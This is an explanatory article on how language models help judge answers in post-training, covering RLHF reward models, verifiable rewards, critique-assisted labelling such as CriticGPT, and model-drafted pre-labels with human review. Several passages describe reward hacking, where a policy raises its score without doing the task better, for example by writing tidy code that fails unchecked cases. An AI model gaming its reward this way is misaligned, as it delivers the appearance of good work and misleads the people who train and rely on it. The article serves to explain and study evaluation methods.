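# AI-assisted evaluation in frontier post-training

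## How judgements become training signals

AI-assisted evaluation is the use of language models to help judge other language models' answers during training. A language model predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. In pretraining, developers train it on a large amount of text from the web, books and code. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model answers and acts. It relies largely on judgements, because somebody or something has to decide which answers are better before training can push the model towards them. People once made nearly all of these judgements, but models now help people make them, check them, or make them on their own.

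A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, then went on to make stray remarks about Jeb Bush, John McCain and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

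Part of that change comes from imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the model learns to reproduce them. But good answers are slow to write, and they don't show the model what to avoid. Comparing answers gets around both problems. Lambert argues in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier for both people and models than writing a good one.

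### From a choice to a label

Suppose a user asks for a short Python function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The policy, meaning the model in training, produces two answers. Answer A reads:

```python
def median(numbers):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
```

Answer B reads:

```python
def median(xs):
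    s, n = sorted(xs), len(xs)
    m = n // 2
    return s[m] if n % 2 else (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

Answer A is tidier but incorrect. It works on any list with an odd number of entries, so a rater who tries 5, 1, 3 gets the correct median, 3, and may stop testing. On 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3, but the median is 2.5. Answer B handles both odd and even lengths.

A rater picks one of two answers. The request, the preferred answer and the rejected answer are recorded together as a preference label. Some rating screens also ask how much better the preferred answer is, on a five- or eight-point scale, though developers commonly reduce this to a plain win or loss before training. The label is relative, and Lambert points out that it can be useful even when both answers are wrong, since one may be less wrong than the other. A rater who overlooks the bug in answer A and prefers that answer leaves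 a record in the same form as a rater who finds the bug.

The historical baseline for this kind of rating is InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 adaptation of its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning, which used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the models' answers to another 33,000 prompts. The third step trained the policy on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

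For each prompt in InstructGPT's second step, a contractor saw between four and nine answers, scored each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and ranked the answers. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so each prompt produced many labels. This was unaided human rating, in which a person judges an answer without seeing any model's assessment of it. A small exception was that contractors sometimes ran simple requests in foreign languages through a translation service.

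The contractors, working unaided, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Because of cost, most comparisons had only one labeller, so a preference for Answer A would usually have gone into the training data without a second contractor checking it.

### From labels to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an answer, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards answers that earn higher rewards. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes, each with a new answer to score, which is far more than 40 people could rate during a training run. A reward model scored the answers instead. This is a second language model that learns from the preference labels to predict how good an answer is. Engineers make one by replacing a language model's final layer, which normally gives probabilities for the next word, with a layer that outputs a single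 score.

Labels contain no scores, only wins and losses, so the training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each item as having a hidden strength and each comparison as a noisy sign of it. If the reward model gives the answers scores $r_B$ and $r_A$, the probability that a rater prefers B is

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_A}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_B - r_A)}} = \sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

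Only the difference counts. Adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over all the labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose a half-trained reward model favours tidy code and scores Answer A at 1.5 and Answer B at 0.5. A rater who has found the bug chooses B. The model gave that choice a probability of $\sigma(-1)$, or about 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. Training therefore raises B's score and lowers A's. Once B scores 2 and A scores 0, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

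If the rater instead misses the bug and chooses A, the loss with the original scores is only 0.31, and training widens the gap in A's favour. The loss depends on the scores and the rater's choice, not on which function works. If seven raters in ten miss the bug, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 0.85 above B, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is 0.7. A reward model that fits its labels perfectly therefore reproduces the raters' mistakes at the same rate. InstructGPT's reward model came close to the limit that its labels allowed. It predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of contractors new to it 69.6% of the time, while contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

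In the last step the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $\pi$ for the policy, the quantity to maximise is the average of

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that starting point. Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02, so an answer that had become 22,000 times as probable as before (a logarithm of 10) would lose 0.2 of its reward.

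The penalty is there because a reward model is only an approximation. If training pushes the policy hard enough, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, as the RLHF Book describes. When raters often miss the bug in Answer A, the policy will probably learn to write well-presented functions that don't handle the even-length case.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. People supplied the labels, but a model gave every score that the policy received during reinforcement learning, so humans did less of the judging than the name suggests.

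### Rewards that a program can compute

A developer can also score the median function with a unit test, a small program that calls the function on 1, 2, 3, 4 and checks that the result is 2.5. Answer B passes and earns 1, while Answer A fails and earns 0, however tidy it looks. This score is a verifiable reward, which a program computes by running tests or by matching an answer against a known result. The reinforcement learning stays much the same, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as the RLHF objective with the reward model replaced. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, credits the name to Tülu 3 in 2024 and the method's popularity to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, in 2025. Lambert also sees developers moving more and more of their computing power to the method.

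Developers chose rule-based rewards partly for convenience and partly to avoid reward hacking, in which the policy finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, only on rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, quotes the company's explanation that a neural reward model may suffer from reward hacking at large scale.

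Verifiable rewards are exact only about what the program checks. Answer A would get full marks if the test suite contained only odd-length lists. Writing the tests therefore still takes human judgement, which can fail in much the same way as a hurried rater's. Unit tests also can't measure whether a function is pleasant to read. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) notes more generally that verifiable rewards are hard to apply to open-ended work, such as proposing research ideas, which has no known answer.

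Reward models remain in use for that reason. DeepSeek R1's final stage combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with reward models for general requests. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented post-training recipe, still includes an RLHF stage. That stage takes its prompts from a public preference dataset, does not train on the dataset's human labels, and gets every reward from a publicly downloadable reward model rather than from human raters.

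### Why developers want help

Human labels are expensive and slow. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, with labels arriving in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. Raters for mathematics and code need booking weeks ahead. Speed matters because the policy keeps changing, and labels work best on answers from the current policy or a closely related one. Labels from a model cost a fraction as much as human labels, according to the Manning print edition of the textbook.

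The other reason is that some answers are hard to judge. OpenAI generally told the InstructGPT contractors to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, which left those answers out of the labels. The bug in a four-line median function takes a minute to find, but a similar bug in a program of several thousand lines may take an expert a day, and a rater paid to compare answers all afternoon will not find it.

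In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, Lambert finds that model-generated data dominates where models are more reliable than people, while people remain essential at the limits of what models can do. Using a model is cheaper for judgements that people could also make. But developers most want help with answers that people cannot check, where they have the least evidence that the model's judgements are right.

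### Five jobs within a judgement

"A model judged the answer" can describe several arrangements with very different parts for people. It helps to divide any judgement into five jobs:

1. Choosing what to judge: selecting the prompts, and the answers to them, that will receive a verdict.
2. Setting the criteria: deciding what makes an answer good and which qualities outrank others.
3. Giving the verdict: applying the criteria to particular answers, as a choice, a ranking or a score.
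4. Checking the verdict: deciding whether a verdict already given should stand, change or go.
5. Turning verdicts into a reward: producing the number that reinforcement learning tries to increase.

In the InstructGPT pipeline, researchers and OpenAI's customers largely determined which tasks were judged, since most of the prompts came from customers. Researchers wrote the instructions for contractors and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Their choices affected the finished model. They had asked contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. Contractors judged the outputs, and were checked mainly through a screening test when they were hired. The only job given to a model was turning the contractors' judgements into a training signal.

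Each newer form of help moves this boundary. In the table, a model takes over a job if its output stands unless a person steps in, and only assists if a person still has to act before anything counts.

| Form of model help | Job the model takes over | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Critique, a written account of an answer's faults, shown to a rater | None; it assists with job 3 | Give the verdict |
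| Pre-label, a label drafted by a model | Job 3 | Accept or correct the draft (job 4) |
| Automated quality control of annotators' work | Job 4, or part of it | Give the verdict; settle flagged cases |
| AI feedback, preference labels or scores from a model | Job 3 | Set the criteria; check samples, if anyone does |
| Rubric, a list of written criteria, applied by a model | Job 3, and job 2 if a model also writes the list | Write or approve the criteria |
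| Grader, a model that scores answers during reinforcement learning | Jobs 3 and 5 | Set the criteria; audit the scores, if anyone does |

A grader and a reward model both produce a number used to train the policy, but the reward model does only job 5, extending existing verdicts on other answers to the new one. A grader evaluates the new answer itself, and its verdict supplies the reward. Models also do part of the first job, whichever row applies. Lambert lists writing new prompts, producing the answers and filtering them among the tasks that developers now give to models.

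## Human raters who see a model's critique before deciding

In critique-assisted labelling, a model called a critic points out an answer's faults, and a person then gives the verdict. The method is meant to help raters who lack the time or knowledge to find faults alone. For example, a rater might prefer a tidy median function that fails on even-length lists because they didn't test it on one.

### The rater's task, with and without help

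An unaided rater comparing the two median functions reads the request, reads both answers, tries a few inputs and records a choice. Trying inputs is the hard part, because the rater has to guess what might break the code.

When the rater has help, the critic first receives the request and one of the answers, then outputs comments, each attached to a quoted piece of the answer. A good comment on Answer A would quote `ordered[len(ordered) // 2]` and point out that an even-length list needs the average of its two middle values. The rater tries an even-length list, sees the wrong median and chooses Answer B. The rater only has to check a fault that the critic has described, rather than search for one.

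Other comments are less useful. The critic might write that the variable names in Answer B are too short, which is true but trivial. Researchers call this a nitpick. It might also write that `sorted` rearranges the user's original list, which is false because `sorted` makes a new list. Researchers call an invented fault like this a hallucinated bug. A rater who doesn't know Python well could believe it and mark Answer B down, so raters have to judge the critique as well as the answers.

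A critique affects the reward model only by changing how often raters choose each answer, because the critique is not part of the preference label. When seven in ten raters missed the bug, Answer A scored about 0.85 higher than Answer B. If critiques cut that share to two in ten, the best-fitting scores would put Answer B about 1.39 higher, because $\sigma(1.39)$ is 0.8, the share of raters who would then choose B. A convincing false critique can move the scores just as far toward the worse answer.

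OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gave early evidence that critiques help raters evaluate summaries. Labellers who saw eight model-written critiques of each summary found 50% more flaws in model-written summaries than a control group that saw none. When people had deliberately written a summary with a subtle flaw, critiques raised the share of labellers who spotted it from 27% to 45%. But a person can evaluate such a summary in about ten minutes, so the experiment didn't show whether critiques help with answers that people struggle to check. The models were also better at detecting that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and this gap was no smaller in larger models.

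### CriticGPT

Two years later, OpenAI turned to code with *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to write critiques. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the study still matters because its contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and almost all of its tasks came from the company's own RLHF data.

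To train the critic, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the rest of the process was ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers. Contractors agreed more often about which critique was better because the inserted bug gave them a known fault to look for.

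OpenAI's tests used both inserted bugs and naturally occurring ones, which were errors that ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had caught. Contractors wrote critiques of the faulty code, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and consult manuals. Some wrote from scratch, while others started with CriticGPT's critique, which they could edit. Those given a critique often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added their own. Contractors then compared critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them.

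### What 63% and 60% mean

On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone to critiques by people alone in 63% of comparisons. Critiques by people with CriticGPT's help beat those by unassisted people 60% of the time. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also reports 63%, but for CriticGPT against ordinary ChatGPT. Before rounding, the two 63% figures were 62.8% and 62.7%.

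Assisted critiques won 60.4% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean that assistance made no difference. This win rate doesn't measure how often assisted people were right or how many more bugs they found. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 58.0% to 62.8%. The more usual 95% interval would be roughly 56% to 65%, so the advantage is moderate but unlikely to be due to chance.

People assisted by CriticGPT also did no better on this measure than CriticGPT alone. Their critiques contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those from unaided people.

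On inserted bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. But most of its training data contained inserted bugs, so the 63% preference rate is a better guide to how it would perform on ordinary answers.

### From better critiques to better labels

Both headline figures describe critiques, not preference labels, and OpenAI did not train a policy on assisted labels. McAleese and colleagues write that the ideal test would compare policies trained with and without critique assistance, but that this was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better policies, though they cautioned that critics may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones.

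One side experiment came much closer to preference labelling and was the study's only test of whether critiques help people choose the right answer. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions gave them no significant help. The researchers suspected that the setup put the critic at a disadvantage, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to find solutions that were hard to tell apart but had generated only one critique of each. They had also used an early critic, so a stronger one might do better.

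CriticGPT had a more encouraging result on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. Some of this difference must come from selection, because CriticGPT had already flagged the answers in the 24% group as suspect. Nobody independently confirmed that the lower ratings were correct. The result is therefore better evidence for using a critic to choose which labels to recheck than for using one to improve the rater's judgment.

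In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it was "beginning the work" of integrating models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labelling pipeline. A search for later confirmation found only coverage of that announcement, so it is not publicly clear whether critics became a routine part of rating at OpenAI. OpenAI's later use of graders doesn't settle the question, because a grader gives the verdict itself instead of helping a human rater reach one.

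### When the critique is wrong

The main objection to critiques is that false ones mislead raters, and OpenAI concedes that "sometimes trainers make labeling mistakes after seeing those hallucinations". Such mistakes may do more damage than ordinary ones. Unaided raters tend to make different mistakes, so a majority vote corrects some of them. A false critique shown to every rater can lead them all to make the same mistake, which a majority vote can't correct.

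*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a very small example from academic peer review. Four people who had all seen the same AI critique of a conference paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement may be due to anchoring, in which people stay close to an opinion they have already seen. Four ratings of one paper can't establish that, but because anchoring is possible, closer agreement among assisted raters is weak evidence of better judgement.

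OpenAI's reply is that people filter out many of the false comments, as the lower rate of hallucinated bugs in assisted critiques suggests. Developers can also adjust how cautious the critic is. CriticGPT's search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques for each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

$$\text{reward model's score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

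A larger $\lambda$ favours longer critiques, which report more real bugs but also more false ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would produce the best labels. Finding out would have meant collecting a separate set of labels at each setting and training on it, which they judged too expensive.

Filtering out false comments also takes time. The contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments were writing detailed code reviews. A rater with a few minutes to choose between two answers would probably let more false comments through, so what the rater sees matters a good deal.

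### Evidence or verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind. Their raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's replies to users were accurate, rather than comparing answers. The researchers then compared the raters' verdicts on 1,918 sentences with those of specially trained fact-checkers.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict.

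They used that measure to divide the work, keeping the model's verdict when confidence was above 0.62 and sending the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people. On those sentences the model was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. A gain of about 11 points on 15% of the sentences should raise overall accuracy by about 1.6 points, which matches the observed gain.

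| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Individual unaided raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of unaided raters | 80.6% |
| Model alone | 87.7% |
| Model, with unaided raters on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| Model, with raters shown evidence on low-confidence sentences | 91.3% |

The division works only if low confidence identifies the sentences the model gets wrong, which was largely true here. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure its benefit, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

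They then compared nine kinds of help on the low-confidence sentences. Only one significantly improved accuracy, from 67.3% for unaided individual raters in this round to 73.3%. It showed raters the model's search results and selected quotations but hid its reasoning and verdict. When the hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which was not a significant difference.

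Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did better still when the model was right, reaching about 85%. When the model was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though several on-screen warnings said the material might be misleading. The two effects roughly cancelled out. In a follow-up, a bonus for accuracy did not reduce the over-reliance. A CriticGPT-style critique is closer to this kind of help than to the quotations alone, because it states a conclusion about the answer. Nobody has run the same comparison on critiques of code, but the result suggests that a critic should give raters something they can check for themselves, such as an input that makes a function fail.

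In a later round, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the model's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters worse. These raters came from the same pool but were more practised, and their individual unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practice may also account for part of the 91.3%, since the round that produced it was open to people who had taken part before. Dividing the sentences by confidence still helped in the later round, where accuracy was 90.3%, so it has firmer support than the assistance does. All of these raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and had no training in fact-checking. Professional raters might gain less from the same help.

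### Help with questions that raters cannot answer

Raters in the DeepMind study could look up the facts. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions that most participants could not answer unaided, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%.

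In their first study, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than if they had accepted the model's answer every time. Half of them had first read model-written arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but it did make them more accurate on questions the model got wrong. The DeepMind team had also tried showing arguments for both sides and found no benefit, perhaps because their version contained so much text that raters ignored it.

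The second study gave people far more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. It recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them test that answer. The group with the list scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong.

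These participants judged factual questions rather than labelling preferences, and newer models might suggest better lines of research. But as models learn more, people benefit less from knowing things that the models don't. Recchia and colleagues concluded that such knowledge had probably helped the participants in a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which they reanalysed. In that experiment, people working with a model had beaten both the model and unaided people.

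*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports some evidence on the other side. People answered exam questions less accurately than a model did but were better at judging its work. On mathematics questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, a small Qwen model was right 46% of the time. People who critiqued its answers reached 53%, and people who assessed its critiques reached 56%. This fits the idea that checking is easier than answering, although the model was weak and people still got more than 40% of the questions wrong.

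### A direct test on preference labels

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, came closest to the experiment that OpenAI had found too expensive. They were building a large preference dataset for reward models at Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun. The same annotators labelled three similar batches of answer pairs with different amounts of help. The researchers then trained a reward model on each batch, starting from one that averaged 71.0 on a set of standard benchmarks.

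Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the average by 0.4 points. In another batch, annotators also saw model-written notes on what a good answer to that particular request should contain, and their labels raised it by 1.1 points. The full protocol, which added search engines and leading language models, raised it by 3.2 points. Reward models trained on these batches before the experiment had already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the notes alone may have made little difference, but the full protocol's gain is too large for this mismatch between batches to explain.

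This is better evidence for assisted labelling than any preference rate between critiques, because it measures what a reward model learned from the labels. But it doesn't isolate the effect of critiques. Annotators also had to check facts with a search engine and ask a language model to run code, and either could have produced much of the improvement. In this comparison, Liu and colleagues trained only a reward model on each batch, not a policy.

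Under the protocol, annotators made the final judgement and were not allowed to rely entirely on a model. But for many objective questions, a model had marked each answer correct or incorrect before an annotator read it. The researchers still count the result as human annotation.

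## Labels drafted by a model and corrected by a person

A pre-label is a label that a model drafts and a person then accepts or corrects. A critique gives the rater evidence, such as the bug in Answer A's tidy median function, but leaves the choice of answer open. With a pre-label, the screen instead opens with "Answer A is better" already selected, often with no reason attached. The rater can confirm this with one click, but to correct it they have to find the bug on their own.

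### From draft to finished label

A typical workflow has four steps. First, a model labels every item, often following much the same instructions that people receive. To label preference pairs, for instance, Liu and colleagues gave models the human annotators' guideline and up to eight human-labelled examples.

Software then selects which drafts a person will see. According to *ACT as Human* (2025), a verifier typically scores how likely each label is to be correct, and people relabel a subset based on those scores. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a study of labelling historical documents, calls selection by confidence the dominant way to combine people with language models.

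Having people check only the drafts the model is unsure about saves money, but many mistakes survive in the confident drafts that nobody reads. When Jain and colleagues divided fact-checking between a model and people, they kept the model's verdict on 1,638 sentences where its confidence was high. Their accuracy figures imply that about 125 of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 80 mistakes by unaided raters on the 280 sentences they judged. Even with perfect raters, overall accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%, because the raters never saw the model's high-confidence mistakes.

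In the third step, a person accepts or corrects each selected draft, sometimes very quickly. *DreamRealm* (2026) reports that 12 annotators from professional data companies judged whether proposed answers matched edited images. They reviewed 500 samples an hour, or about one every seven seconds, at CNY 0.0568 (less than one US cent) per sample. They discarded samples they were unsure about.

The workflow ends with an audit. DreamRealm's reviewers checked every group of related images, and work that failed went to a different annotator. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project to label personal information in text, where auditors reviewed only 10–15% of the production data because reviewing was slow and costly. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, auditing one label in eight and fixing every mistake found raises accuracy only from 90% to 91.25%,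 so an audit of that size is better for measuring label quality than for improving it.

### When correcting a draft beats starting fresh

Three numbers determine how accurate the reviewed labels are. Let $a$ be the probability that a draft is right, $d$ the share of wrong drafts that reviewers fix, and $s$ the share of right drafts that they spoil by changing them. Then

$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-s) + (1-a)d.$$

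Suppose a model drafts labels for 1,000 pairs of answers and gets 850 right. A reviewer then wrongly changes 2% of the correct labels, which leaves 833. If the reviewer also fixes half of the 150 wrong labels, that adds 75 correct ones, and the final accuracy is 90.8%. If the reviewer fixes only a fifth of them, that adds 30, and the final accuracy is 86.3%.

Now suppose the same person would label 88% of pairs correctly without help. Correcting drafts is then better than starting fresh in the first case and worse in the second. The break-even point comes from setting the two accuracies equal:

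$$0.833 + 0.15d = 0.88, \qquad d = \frac{0.047}{0.15} \approx 0.31.$$

A reviewer therefore has to catch nearly a third of the model's mistakes before the drafts do any good.

The formula also covers a rater who ignores the drafts. If that rater is right 88% of the time whether or not the model is, then $s$ is 0.12, $d$ is 0.88 and final accuracy is 88%, but the rater saves no time. A reviewer who accepts every draft has $s$ and $d$ equal to zero and produces labels that are 85% accurate almost instantly. Most reviewers fall somewhere in between, and as they trust the drafts more, they spoil fewer right ones but also fix fewer wrong ones.

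As drafts become more accurate, a reviewer must fix a larger share of the mistakes for review to improve the labels. Review raises accuracy only if $(1-a)d > as$, where $a$ is the accuracy of the drafts, $d$ is the share of wrong labels the reviewer fixes, and $s$ is the share of correct labels the reviewer spoils. If the reviewer spoils 2% of the correct labels, they must fix more than about 11% of the mistakes when the drafts are 85% accurate, and more than 38% when the drafts are 95% accurate. If they fixed only 20% of the mistakes in the more accurate drafts, review would lower accuracy from 95% to 94.1%.

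The remaining mistakes are also of a different kind. In the example that ended at 86.3%, 137 labels were wrong, including 120 model mistakes that the reviewer did not correct. An unaided rater would have made a similar number of mistakes, 120, but the model's mistakes are more likely to follow a pattern, as happens when every rater is shown the same false critique.

The DeepMind study gives a rough idea of real values for $s$ and $d$. On the difficult sentences, the accuracy of its unaided raters implies an $s$ of 0.29 and a $d$ of 0.62. Among raters who saw the model's evidence, reasoning and verdict, $s$ was only 0.14, but their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that $d$ was also lower, at about 0.45.

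Jain and colleagues also tested showing raters only the model's verdict, which is very close to a bare pre-label. This helped when the model was right and did no statistically significant harm when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score made the harm significant. Every form of help in the study slowed raters down.

### What suggestions do to annotators

Unlike the DeepMind sentences, many judgements in post-training have no right answer, such as which of two responses has the better tone. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested suggested labels on one such subjective task, with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

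The main experiment used 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about COVID-19. Annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends. Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided, and three others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 as a line of text, as text that identified the suggestions as coming from AI, or as highlighted options in the form.

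The assisted groups averaged between 66 and 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group, although Schroeder and colleagues had expected the suggestions to save time. The assisted groups also had to answer a short question about the quality of the suggestions, which may explain the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group.

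A majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they could not see its suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the shift. The number of quotes labeled as coming from people who based their vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19 when annotators saw text suggestions, so a researcher using the assisted labels would have reached a different conclusion about what had motivated people.

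Assisted labels also made GPT-4 look much more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored its suggestions against the human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is highest when a model gives all the labels people chose and no others. The same suggestions scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen them. A developer who estimates $a$ by comparing drafts with their corrected versions will therefore tend to overestimate it, and may then decide that fewer drafts need review.

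The assisted labels may not have been worse, since people can easily overlook one of 20 options and some suggestions may have reminded them of labels they would have endorsed anyway. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) found evidence of such omissions in a project that labelled what a piece of text reveals about its speaker. On examples selected largely because people and a model disagreed, the original human labels were usually right but often captured only about half of what they should have. For example, annotators missed that an Italian speaker who said "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was probably vegetarian. Because of how the examples were selected, they overstate how often people miss things in general. Preference labels also have only two main options, so raters have fewer options to overlook, though they can still miss plenty in the answers they are comparing.

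Smaller studies have also found time savings. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight people marked the opinions expressed in texts, and suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, about 30%. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts, then labeled without drafts. Working without drafts took about 50% longer, and agreement fell only slightly. *AnnoABSA* also cites larger savings in other work, including a 73% reduction in the time taken to label propaganda in tweets.

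The difference may come from how annotators spend their time. A draft saves most of the steps when entering a label takes several, but it is one more thing to read when most of the work is reading and thinking. Preference labelling involves a lot of reading and very little data entry, so the results from Schroeder and colleagues are probably the better guide, though they did not test preference labelling directly.

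Companies that sell annotation tools have an interest in advertising time savings, and their figures are unproven until someone measures the quality of the resulting labels. Reviewers can work fastest by accepting every draft without reading it, so a figure for time saved is of little use without an estimate of how many wrong drafts they fixed.

### Keeping the draft from deciding the label

One remedy is to hide the model's labels until annotators have recorded their own judgement, as WhoSaidIt did. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring people to decide before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance on it. The model's label then serves as a check on the person's work. But the person has to do all the labelling, which loses most of the time that a pre-label is supposed to save.

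Double Triangle Annotation instead shows people two conflicting drafts, so they cannot just accept a single suggestion. Showing the DeepMind raters arguments for both verdicts did not make them more accurate, though two short labels may work better than two long arguments.

### LegalRewardBench

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete process in which a model scores answers and people verify the result. The benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, measures how well reward models judge answers about Chinese law. Each item contains a preference pair (a chosen and a rejected answer) and a reference answer. The same method could produce training data.

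The researchers first collected legal tasks from exams, existing benchmarks and in-house sources, and had about 30 models answer them. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each task, listing what a sound answer had to contain. One rubric, for a task about an unpaid fine, required the answer to give the daily surcharge of 3% and state that the surcharge could not exceed the original fine.

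Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then scored most answers from 0 to 100 against the rubrics. Simple rules scored three kinds of task whose answers were easy to check, such as predicting a prison sentence, where an answer lost one point for every month of error. The researchers created draft preferences by pairing answers whose scores differed by at least 10% and requiring the higher-scoring answer to rank in the top half.

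Five master's students in law then verified the pairs. They were told to choose the better answer themselves, using the rubric as the main criterion. They could ask a language model to help them understand a long question, but not to analyse the answers. The exception was writing tasks, where they could also read the scoring model's reasons for each score because these tasks had long background materials and many criteria.

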